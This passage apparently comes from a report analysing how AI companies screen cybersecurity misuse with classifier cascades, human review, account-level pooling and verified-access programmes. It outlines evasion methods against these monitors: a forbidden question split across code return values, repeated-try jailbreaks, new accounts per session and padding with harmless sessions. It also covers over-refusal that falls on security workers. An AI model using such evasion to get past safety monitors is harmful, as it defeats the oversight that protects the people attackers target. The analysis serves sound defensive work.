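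| System | Cost, relative to the old design | Refusals on live traffic | Serious jailbreaks per 1,000 attempts |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Separate prompt and reply classifiers | 100% | 0.073% | 0.019 |
| One classifier reading both | 150% | 0.038% | 0.009 |
| Two language models in a cascade | 27.8% | 0.036% | 0.009 |
| Probe, then joint score | 3.5% | 0.050% | 0.005 |

Going from one classifier to two in a cascade hardly changed the refusal rate, but it reduced compute. The newer, more efficient classifier alone cut compute to a third, and staging roughly halved what was left. The smaller model uses a third as much compute as the larger one and processes all traffic, while the larger one processes about 10%, so the pair uses about 43% as much compute as running the larger one on everything. The smaller model accounts for nearly four-fifths of that, which is why replacing it with a probe that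 uses almost no compute helped so much.

This is weaker evidence that cascades improve precision than it appears. Developers can use a second stage to reduce false alarms, catch more attacks or lower running costs, and Anthropic seems to have used it mostly to lower costs. The apparent gain in robustness is also uncertain, because the last row of the table rests on a single serious jailbreak in about 198,000 attempts, which is compatible with a true rate anywhere from almost zero to 0.028 per 1,000.

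### OpenAI's cascade for Codex

OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) describes a two-stage cascade for screening cybersecurity content in a coding assistant. A fast classifier flags content that concerns cybersecurity. A language model called the safety reasoner then reasons through the policy and classifies the flagged content as harmful, high-risk dual use or neither.

OpenAI set the topic classifier to catch at least 90% of cybersecurity content. The company tested the reasoner on a deliberately hard set of borderline dual-use cases and jailbreaks that had worked on an earlier version. Security experts labeled the set.

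| What the reasoner judged | Recall | Precision |
|---|---:|---:|
| User prompts | 77.8% | 37.1% |
| Model replies | 88.8% | 24.1% |

Multiplying the recall of the two stages gives an overall recall of about 70% for prompts and 80% for replies. These figures are rough because the 90% applies to all security content, not just malicious requests. Openly malicious requests are probably easier to recognise as security-related, and disguised ones harder.

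The precision figures are a poor guide to performance on live traffic, where harmful cases are presumably much rarer than in the test. If one test prompt in ten was high-risk or harmful, the reasoner wrongly flagged about 15% of the rest, and if three in ten were, more than half. Either way, the false positive rate on hard cases is far above the 1% in the worked example. The labels also follow OpenAI's policy, so precision at detecting malicious intent would be lower still.

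A topic filter also sends nearly everyone who works in security to the reasoner and hardly anyone else. Ordinary programmers therefore benefit most from the cascade, and the reasoner's mistakes fall almost entirely on defenders.

The recall figures understate how well attackers will do when they can keep trying. The UK AI Security Institute tested the reasoner before release and needed about ten hours to find a single-message jailbreak. With up to 200 tries per request, the jailbreak succeeded on 77.8% of a set of forbidden cyber requests. OpenAI acknowledged that the reasoner needed further hardening but did not think the findings justified delaying the launch, because the reasoner was only one layer of the safeguards.

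### When both stages make the same mistakes

Two classifiers that read the same text tend to fail on the same cases. Developers often train them on similar examples with labels from the same policy, and some misleading features are in the text itself. Exploit code in an intrusion report, for example, raises the scores of small and large models alike. Google's tests found the same pattern in two different kinds of classifier. The selected probe and Gemini 2.5 Flash both had their highest false positive rates on benign security material and their lowest recall on attacks rewritten as stories.

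In a cascade that requires both tests to agree, shared false alarms are a bigger problem than shared misses. If both tests flag the same innocent users, the second one removes hardly any false alarms. Adding the language model doesn't lower recall any further if it misses only attacks that the probe has already let through.

Giving the stages different information can reduce the overlap. Cunningham and colleagues compared how their classifiers ranked a set of jailbreak attempts, and the probe and the small language model agreed less than two language models did. Averaging the probe with the small model also stopped more attacks than averaging the two language models, at the same refusal rate on a set of ordinary conversations. The probe uses the guarded model's internal states, which may show signs of a disguised request even when its wording looks harmless.

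This finding shows that the two methods miss different attacks. It doesn't show that their false alarms differ, and false alarms matter more for precision than missed attacks do. The researchers also noticed that the probe flagged more benign scientific requests than the language models did.

Showing a classifier more of the exchange helps too. In one attack on Anthropic's older system, the attacker scattered pieces of a forbidden question through a codebase as the return values of several functions, then told the model to join them up and answer. The prompt looked like ordinary code. A classifier that reads the reply alongside the prompt has a better chance, because the model has to reassemble the question in order to answer it. This approach roughly halved the rate of serious jailbreaks. (Such tricks can also make the model worse at its job. Two of them cut Claude Opus 4's score on a test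 of graduate-level science from 74% to 49% and 32%.)

Adding stages can't make screening more accurate than the available information allows. In the earlier invented split of the same million sessions, a perfect reader of the requests could reach 70% recall only at 2.8% precision. The cascade in the worked example reaches 15% precision at 86% recall, so it must be using something beyond the wording of the request, such as the files, the target or the assistant's actions. If those don't distinguish malicious sessions from benign ones, no number of models can reach 15% precision at that recall.

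### What a human reviewer adds

A reviewer faces the same limit. A transcript may contain clues, such as a question about how to sell the data, but it can't prove who the user is or whether they have permission.

The assumed 5% error rate on wrong flags may be too low. When three security experts rated proof-of-concept requests, two of them disagreed about 18% of the time on whether a request was safe or risky. A reviewer who was wrong 18% of the time on both kinds of flag would confirm 70 of the 86 correct flags and 90 of the 500 wrong ones, so precision would be 44% instead of 75%.

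OpenAI's testing suggests similar difficulty. Testers spent 2,151 hours looking for harmful exchanges that the safety reasoner had wrongly cleared, and submitted 279 reports. OpenAI counted a report as a miss only if two expert labellers agreed that it was one, and they confirmed 132, fewer than half.

Requiring two reviewers to agree would help if their errors were independent. With 5% error rates, both would confirm only about one of the 500 wrong flags. But if the 25 sessions that the first reviewer wrongly confirmed would look malicious to anyone, a second reviewer would remove none of them and might still dismiss several more real attacks.

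The earlier stages make the reviewers' job manageable. The language model flags 586 of every million sessions, which take about 49 hours to read at five minutes each. At the volume estimated for Codex in June, this would require about 22 full-time reviewers a day, compared with more than 1,800 if they read everything the probe escalated. One in seven of the sessions they read would be a real case, rather than one in several hundred. This should make them less likely to miss real cases, since people tend to overlook targets that are rare.

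Delay is harder to fix. A programmer expects an answer within seconds, but a reviewer may take hours. Until then the company has to act on the language model's flags, so it interrupts all 586 users the model flagged, of whom 15% are malicious. The reviewer's 75% applies only to later actions such as a warning or a suspension. A slower automated stage also adds delay. In its technical report, OpenAI says that gpt-oss-safeguard, a published model similar to the safety reasoner, can take a lot of time and computing, and that a conventional classifier trained on tens of thousands of good labels can still classify better.

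A company can instead let the answer through and investigate later. In a 2025 safeguards plan, Anthropic described fast real-time classifiers backed by more powerful ones that look for jailbreaks offline. This avoids interrupting innocent users while the slower check runs, but an attacker may have the exploit before it finishes.

Some customers don't allow human review at all. According to OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026), eligible business customers can have OpenAI delete their prompts and replies after processing each request, and its staff cannot review them. In certain other cases, OpenAI keeps encrypted logs but excludes them from human review unless the law requires it. Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026) reports that the company has also been testing a system that would send it only a narrow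 safety signal, not the conversation behind it.

Customers have good reason to want these arrangements, which protect confidential code. But the arrangements also remove the stage that raised precision from 15% to 75% in the example. Someone who receives only a signal can't read the session to check whether the signal is wrong, so an innocent customer may have to hand over the conversation to show that it did nothing wrong.

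### Confirming flags or settling doubtful cases

In the designs described so far, the second test checks everything the first one flags. The cascade that Kramár and colleagues at Google built for Gemini instead starts with a probe that has two thresholds. The probe clears prompts that score below the lower threshold and flags those that score above the upper one, both without a second check. A language model decides only the cases in between.

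The combined rates then have two parts:

combined recall = share of malicious cases flagged outright + share in the middle band × r₂

combined false positive rate = share of benign cases flagged outright + share in the middle band × f₂

Now r₂ and f₂ are the language model's rates within the band. Suppose the probe in the worked example gives very high scores to 40 of the 95 malicious sessions it marks as suspicious, and to 100 of the 49,995 benign ones. If the language model's rates stay at 90% and 1%, the two designs compare as follows.

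| Use of the language model | Attacks caught | Benign sessions flagged | Precision |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Confirms every flag | 86 | 500 | 15% |
| Decides only the middle band | 90 | 599 | 13% |

Acting on the probe's most confident flags without consulting the language model catches the four attacks that the language model would have wrongly cleared, but adds 99 false alarms. That is about 25 false alarms per additional attack caught, which is well worth accepting if a flag triggers only a fallback or a refusal, but far too many if it triggers a ban. The screen can also block the clearest cases sooner because it doesn't have to wait for the slower model.

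The result depends on how accurate the probe's highest scores are in live traffic. If it gave very high scores to 1,000 benign sessions instead of 100, which is still only one in a thousand, precision would fall to about 6%. Requiring confirmation protects against this kind of error because the language model can overrule even the probe's highest scores. Anthropic's weighted score is a compromise, since the classifier reads every escalated exchange but a high enough probe score can outweigh the classifier's.

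In Google's tests, the combination worked best when the language model decided about 8% of cases. It then had a lower weighted error than either the probe or Gemini 2.5 Flash alone, and a cascade could beat Flash at about a fiftieth of its cost. The margins of error were wide enough that the ranking could be partly luck. Sending more than about 8% of cases to the language model made the results worse because, on balance, the probe's answers were better on prompts where it was already confident.

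## Judging accounts and vetting users

No cascade can tell a hired tester from an intruder if their sessions don't differ. Information that distinguishes them may exist outside the sessions, so a company can look at what else an account has done or check who its users are before they ask for anything.

### Two flags on one account

Pooling means counting flags by account and acting only when an account has several. Suppose a million accounts each run 20 sessions a month, and 100 of the accounts are malicious. The screen wrongly flags 0.05% of benign sessions, the same rate as the two-stage cascade in the worked example. Three of each malicious account's 20 sessions are malicious, and the screen has an 86% chance of catching each one. All these figures are assumptions, and so is the independence of the errors.

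A benign account then has about a 1% chance of getting at least one flag in a month, but only a 0.0047% chance of getting two or more. A company that acts on the first flag catches nearly every malicious account along with 9,952 benign ones, so its precision is 1%. If it waits for a second flag, it catches 95 malicious accounts and 47 benign ones, and precision rises to 67%.

The last two columns show the result if one benign account in 1,000 belongs to someone who does security work and the screen flags 10% of that person's sessions.

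| Flags required | Malicious accounts caught | Benign accounts flagged, equal rates | Precision, equal rates | Benign accounts flagged, some security workers | Precision, some security workers |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 | 100 | 9,952 | 1.0% | 10,820 | 0.9% |
| 2 | 95 | 47 | 67% | 655 | 13% |
| 3 | 64 | fewer than 1 | over 99% | 323 | 17% |

The average false positive rate by session has risen only from 0.05% to 0.06%, yet precision with two flags has fallen from 67% to 13%. An ordinary programmer would be flagged twice only by coincidence, but a malware analyst doing routine work has a 61% chance of two or more flags in a month. These analysts hold 8% of the benign accounts with at least one flag, but 93% of those with at least two. The second flag is therefore mostly evidence that the user works in security, which the first flag already suggested.

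Requiring a third flag barely helps. Precision rises to 17%, but a third of the attackers that the two-flag rule caught now escape.

Pooling still helps decide which accounts to investigate. At half an hour per account, reviewing all 750 accounts with two flags would take 375 hours and find an attacker about every four hours. But 67% and 13% are both below the 80% precision assumed earlier for bans, so a second flag should not trigger an automatic ban.

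### New accounts and shared accounts

An attacker can defeat the two-flag rule by opening a new account for each malicious session. Each account then gets at most one flag from those sessions, and recall drops from 95% to almost nothing. Requiring payment or a verified identity makes new accounts more expensive, but attackers can reduce that expense by using stolen cards and borrowed names.

Shared accounts cause the opposite problem. A firm whose 200 programmers share an account runs 4,000 sessions a month, so at a false positive rate of 0.05% it should expect two false alarms a month. The account has a 59% chance of reaching the two-flag threshold even if every programmer is innocent.

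The company could instead count flags as a share of sessions, which is fairer to big customers but easy to manipulate. An attacker with three flags in 20 sessions has a flag rate of 15%, but can lower it to 1% by having an agent run 280 harmless sessions as well.

*Benchmarking Misuse Mitigation Against Covert Adversaries* (2025) tested pooling a user's questions to detect attacks that split a harmful task into innocent-looking questions. A monitor that considered the user's earlier questions consistently beat one that judged each sequence alone. Detection was still difficult, especially when attackers mixed in benign questions.

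That kind of monitor needs a way to tell which questions came from the same user. *TwinGate* (2026) describes a defence that remembers earlier requests even when the provider can't trace them to individuals, and reports that it substantially outperformed other defences against attacks split across several requests. But linking strangers' requests creates a new source of false alarms, because unrelated harmless requests can look harmful when combined, as *Decomposition Attacks Across Unlinkable Identities* (2026) points out.

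### How OpenAI treats suspicious accounts

OpenAI has pooled evidence by account since it launched GPT-5.3-Codex in February 2026. When the safety reasoner flags a Codex session, OpenAI runs a deeper automated analysis, and in some high-risk cases a person reviews it. OpenAI also records strikes against the account and sends some high-risk traffic to less capable models. According to OpenAI, an older version of its notice to users reads "Your conversations have multiple flags for possible cybersecurity risk".

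At that launch, logged-in users had the model's advanced security capabilities by default. Users who often used them for high-risk dual-use work had to verify their identity to keep access. OpenAI could also warn, restrict, suspend or ban an account, depending on how serious the case looked.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a milder step. The company trained Astra with a second, stricter refusal boundary, which it turns on for accounts it considers higher-risk. Under this setting, the model refuses most of the dual-use work it would normally do, and the monitoring systems take in more context. OpenAI may also invite the user to apply for verified access.

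At 13% precision, a company can justify a gradual response, such as a stricter setting, far more easily than a ban. OpenAI calls account-level enforcement "a coarse tool in an inherently dual-use domain".

On the API, OpenAI suspends access for seven days, though a customer can ask support to restore it sooner. If the customer labels each end user's traffic, OpenAI suspends an individual user only after warnings and a human review.

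Ordinary programmers sometimes receive misuse warnings too. In *My Pro 5x Account Received a False “Cyber Abuse” Warning Email*, a Codex customer, horiyuko157, reported using Codex for normal HTML and CSS work. OpenAI replied that the workflow might have resembled misuse, but that only a manual review could confirm the cause. This single report doesn't show how common such warnings are.

### How vetting changes the base rate

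Vetting sorts users into groups with different base rates of malicious intent, so the same request can be more likely to be malicious when it comes from one group than from another. Vetting doesn't make the classifier itself more accurate.

The earlier invented split of a million sessions included 2,500 with dual-use requests, 50 of them malicious. Suppose vetting moves 80% of the legitimate sessions into a verified group, along with one malicious session. (Both shares are assumptions.)

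| Senders of dual-use requests | Malicious sessions | Benign sessions | Malicious share |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Everyone, before vetting | 50 | 2,450 | 2% |
| Verified users | 1 | 1,960 | 0.05% |
| Everyone else, after vetting | 49 | 490 | 9% |

The company can now answer verified users and keep blocking the rest. It blocks 490 benign sessions instead of 2,450 and lets only one more malicious session through. Precision on the blocked requests rises from 2% to 9%, although the text of the requests hasn't changed.

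The people behind those 490 sessions have done nothing new, but a dual-use request from them looks more than four times as suspicious as before because most of their colleagues have left the group. A company might respond by making its rules for unverified users even stricter.

The benefit depends on keeping attackers out of the verified group. If a missed attack does 200 times as much harm as a wrong refusal, as assumed earlier, opening access to this group is worthwhile only if fewer than ten of the 50 malicious sessions get in. That limit would be lower if verified access made each attack more damaging. As with PreCheck, attackers know that getting into the trusted group would help them.

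### Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program

Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* has had three tiers since October 2026.

| Tier | Permitted work | Who can apply | Maximum users | Target for a decision |
|---|---|---|---:|---|
| Defense Access | Incident response, malware analysis, confirming vulnerabilities | Organisations and individuals with a paid plan | No default limit | Two days |
| Red Team Access | Authorised penetration testing, exploit development | Organisations | 75 | Two weeks, currently longer |
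| Specialized Access | Authorised testing of critical infrastructure, research into the most severe techniques | Organisations | 25 | None |

No tier allows denial-of-service attacks, mass destruction of data, physical damage, extortion, election interference or any request with stated malicious intent. Anthropic warns that approved users may still run into blocks on permitted work.

An individual has to show a government photo ID and may have to take a live selfie. An organisation gives its legal name, address and registration number, and describes its security work.

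Red Team Access requires more evidence. A testing firm can offer an industry accreditation or a recent credit for finding a publicly catalogued flaw. A small firm without such proof must be at least a year old, employ two certified testers and supply a client reference, a redacted contract or a redacted report. In-house teams must name their leader, give their headcount and confirm that someone with authority over the systems approves each test in advance. Specialized Access involves an in-depth review conducted with the US government.

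These checks are strong evidence of who the applicants are and whether they do security work for a living. They are weaker evidence that an applicant has permission for a particular job. A confirmation about future tests is only a promise, and a firm with excellent credentials can still attack the wrong system.

Approval normally covers only an organisation's own code and systems, plus independent bug hunting within the programme's rules. A firm that tests its clients' systems must apply for a separate approval, and Anthropic aims to decide on the application in about a week. The firm's own staff must operate the model and review what the client receives. Anthropic doesn't yet accept applications for products that let customers prompt the model themselves.

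### OpenAI's Daybreak

OpenAI started its programme as Trusted Access for Cyber in February 2026. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) acknowledges that restrictions meant to prevent harm had got in the way of good-faith security work.

OpenAI now calls the programme Daybreak and offers two tiers. Daybreak Blue, which is open to individuals and organisations, reduces refusals for work such as malware analysis, incident response and checking patches. Daybreak Red, normally for organisations only, covers more advanced authorised testing and includes GPT-5.6 Cyber. The stronger GPT-6 Cyber requires a further approval.

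Individuals must be at least 18, have a paid plan, pass an identity check and protect their account with a physical security key. Approved users must switch Daybreak on before a request, or the standard safeguards apply. OpenAI bars customers from reselling their access, building it into products for outsiders, or testing systems without explicit authorisation.

Verification greatly affects what a user can do. In OpenAI's tests of GPT-5.6 Sol, Daybreak Blue raised the completion rate from 5% to 90% for proof-of-concept exploits and from 8% to 66% for simulated attacks on a customer's defences. But Blue doesn't reduce refusals on the newest models. A security worker who wants GPT-6.2 Astra with fewer refusals needs Red, which individuals can't currently apply for.

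Like Anthropic's programme, Daybreak approves people and organisations and leaves them to keep each job within its limits. OpenAI tells developers to check every sensitive action by an agent against the approved scope and deny anything unauthorised. This check could catch an honest tester's agent straying onto the wrong network, but a dishonest tester could get around it because they control the list of approved targets.

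### Stolen and dishonestly obtained access

A verified account is worth more to a thief than an ordinary one, because the thief would face fewer refusals, just as the defender does. The blog post *GPT-6 Astra goes critical and OpenAI keeps the key* (2026) describes how a Discord group reached Anthropic's restricted Mythos Preview model by guessing its web address and using a contractor's access.

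Anthropic requires Defense Access organisations to use multi-factor authentication and replace their API keys at least every seven days. From 15 December 2026, they must use phishing-resistant authentication and can't use long-lived keys. In the theft described earlier, criminals used a company's key for about three weeks. A seven-day key would have cut that to a week at most, unless the thieves could steal the replacement too. For GPT-6 Cyber, OpenAI also requires API customers to list the internet addresses they will connect from.

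These measures don't stop someone who gets approved dishonestly. OpenAI's list of remaining risks for GPT-5.3-Codex includes mistakes by its identity-checking contractor and banned users who return under new identities. A genuine penetration tester who decides to rob a client would pass an identity check without any deception.

Both companies therefore keep monitoring verified users. The square-root result from airport screening also supports checking a low-risk group less often rather than never. But a flag in this group would be weak evidence. With one malicious session in 1,961, if a screen flagged 86% of malicious sessions and 1% of benign ones, only about 4% of the flagged sessions would be malicious. The screen's false positive rate on security work might well be higher than 1%, which would lower that share further.

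### Privacy, delays and the people left out

Anthropic normally requires everyone in its programme to let it retain their data so it can look for misuse. Some organisations that already have an exemption can keep it. Amazon Bedrock, a service that runs models for business customers, doesn't yet support human review of flags, so only exempt organisations can use the programme there.

The users who most need privacy may find the checks hardest to accept. A consultant may have promised clients not to let outsiders keep their code, and an independent researcher may prefer not to give a photo ID to a company whose products they criticise. They can still use the standard models, but those will block more of their work.

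Delays matter most in an emergency. Even a two-day wait, which is quick for an application, is very long for a firm that has just discovered intruders. Anthropic gives Red Team applicants any lower tier they qualify for while they wait, which helps with incident response but not with exploit work.

Individuals can't qualify for Anthropic's two higher tiers, which are limited to organisations, and a new testing firm without recognised credentials must wait until it has been in business for a year. An earlier version of Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program*, from October, also gives reasons for turning organisations down. Under that version, Anthropic is more cautious about organisations that mainly serve military, intelligence or police customers, because they might pass on the capabilities. It also considers whether a government could compel an organisation to share its access.

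OpenAI doesn't offer Daybreak in every region. Fortune (2026) reported that the company gave Astra's full cybersecurity capabilities first to a small group that included the US government and companies protecting critical infrastructure, but declined to name the organisations. The secrecy might protect them from attackers, but it also makes it hard for outsiders to judge whether the selection was fair.

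Applicants have also complained about unexplained rejections. In *["Trusted Access for Cyber" Failing Verification despite Persona Success](#)*

In a thread on OpenAI's forum, a security researcher describes passing the identity check but still getting a message that the account might be ineligible. Anthropic had approved the same person instantly, and OpenAI had approved a colleague on the same team after a few tries. OpenAI replied that it could not override or explain the result, and that the process allowed no retries or appeals.

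OpenAI now lets applicants try again if the verification page offers another attempt, but support staff still can't overturn a decision or give details of the checks behind it. Anthropic lets rejected applicants reapply after seven days.

Approved users can also lose access. OpenAI removed some individuals' Daybreak Blue access because of a technical fault, apologised, and asked them to apply again. One of them reports in *Daybreak Blue/TAC access lost due to confirmed technical issue* that the new check found the account ineligible. Another user says in *Pro 20x Account Deactivated Due to Potential Guardrail False Positives* that OpenAI deactivated an account it had approved for security work. Neither thread establishes why, but both show how a wrong decision can harm someone whose work depends on the access.

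### Four designs on the same traffic

The table below compares four designs on the running example of a million sessions, 100 of them malicious. The error rates are those assumed in the earlier examples, not measurements of any company's system. The table omits pooling by account because that design's results are counts of accounts, not sessions.

If vetting users for verified access removes 400 of the 500 false alarms left after two stages, and no attacker gets verified, the screen flags 86 malicious sessions and 100 benign ones, for a precision of 46%.

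Vetting may remove fewer than 400 false alarms. In the earlier estimates for Gemini, only about half of the false alarms came from security work. If the same were true here and 80% of those users got verified, vetting would remove 200 false alarms and precision would be 22%. Verified attackers would hardly change precision, but they would lower recall. If vetting did remove 400 false alarms, but five of the 86 attack sessions came from verified attackers whom the screen no longer flagged, precision would be 45% and missed attacks would rise from 14 to 19.

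A company could also combine verified access with human review. At the reviewer error rates assumed earlier, 77 malicious sessions and five benign ones would remain, for a precision of 94%. The remaining benign cases might be harder to judge than average, which would lower that figure.

| Design | Recall | False alarms per million sessions | Precision | Cost | Main weakness |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---|---|
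| Single classifier | 90% | 9,999 | 0.9% | One classifier on all traffic | Nearly every flag is wrong |
| Two stages | 86% | 500 | 15% | A probe on all traffic and a language model on 5% of it | Both stages may make the same mistakes, especially on security work |
| Two stages with human review | 77% | 25 | 75% | The two stages plus about 49 hours of reading | Review comes too late to stop an answer and can't prove permission |
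| Two stages with verified access | 86% | 100 | 46% | The two stages plus identity checks and account security | Attackers may steal or cheat their way in, and some defenders can't qualify |
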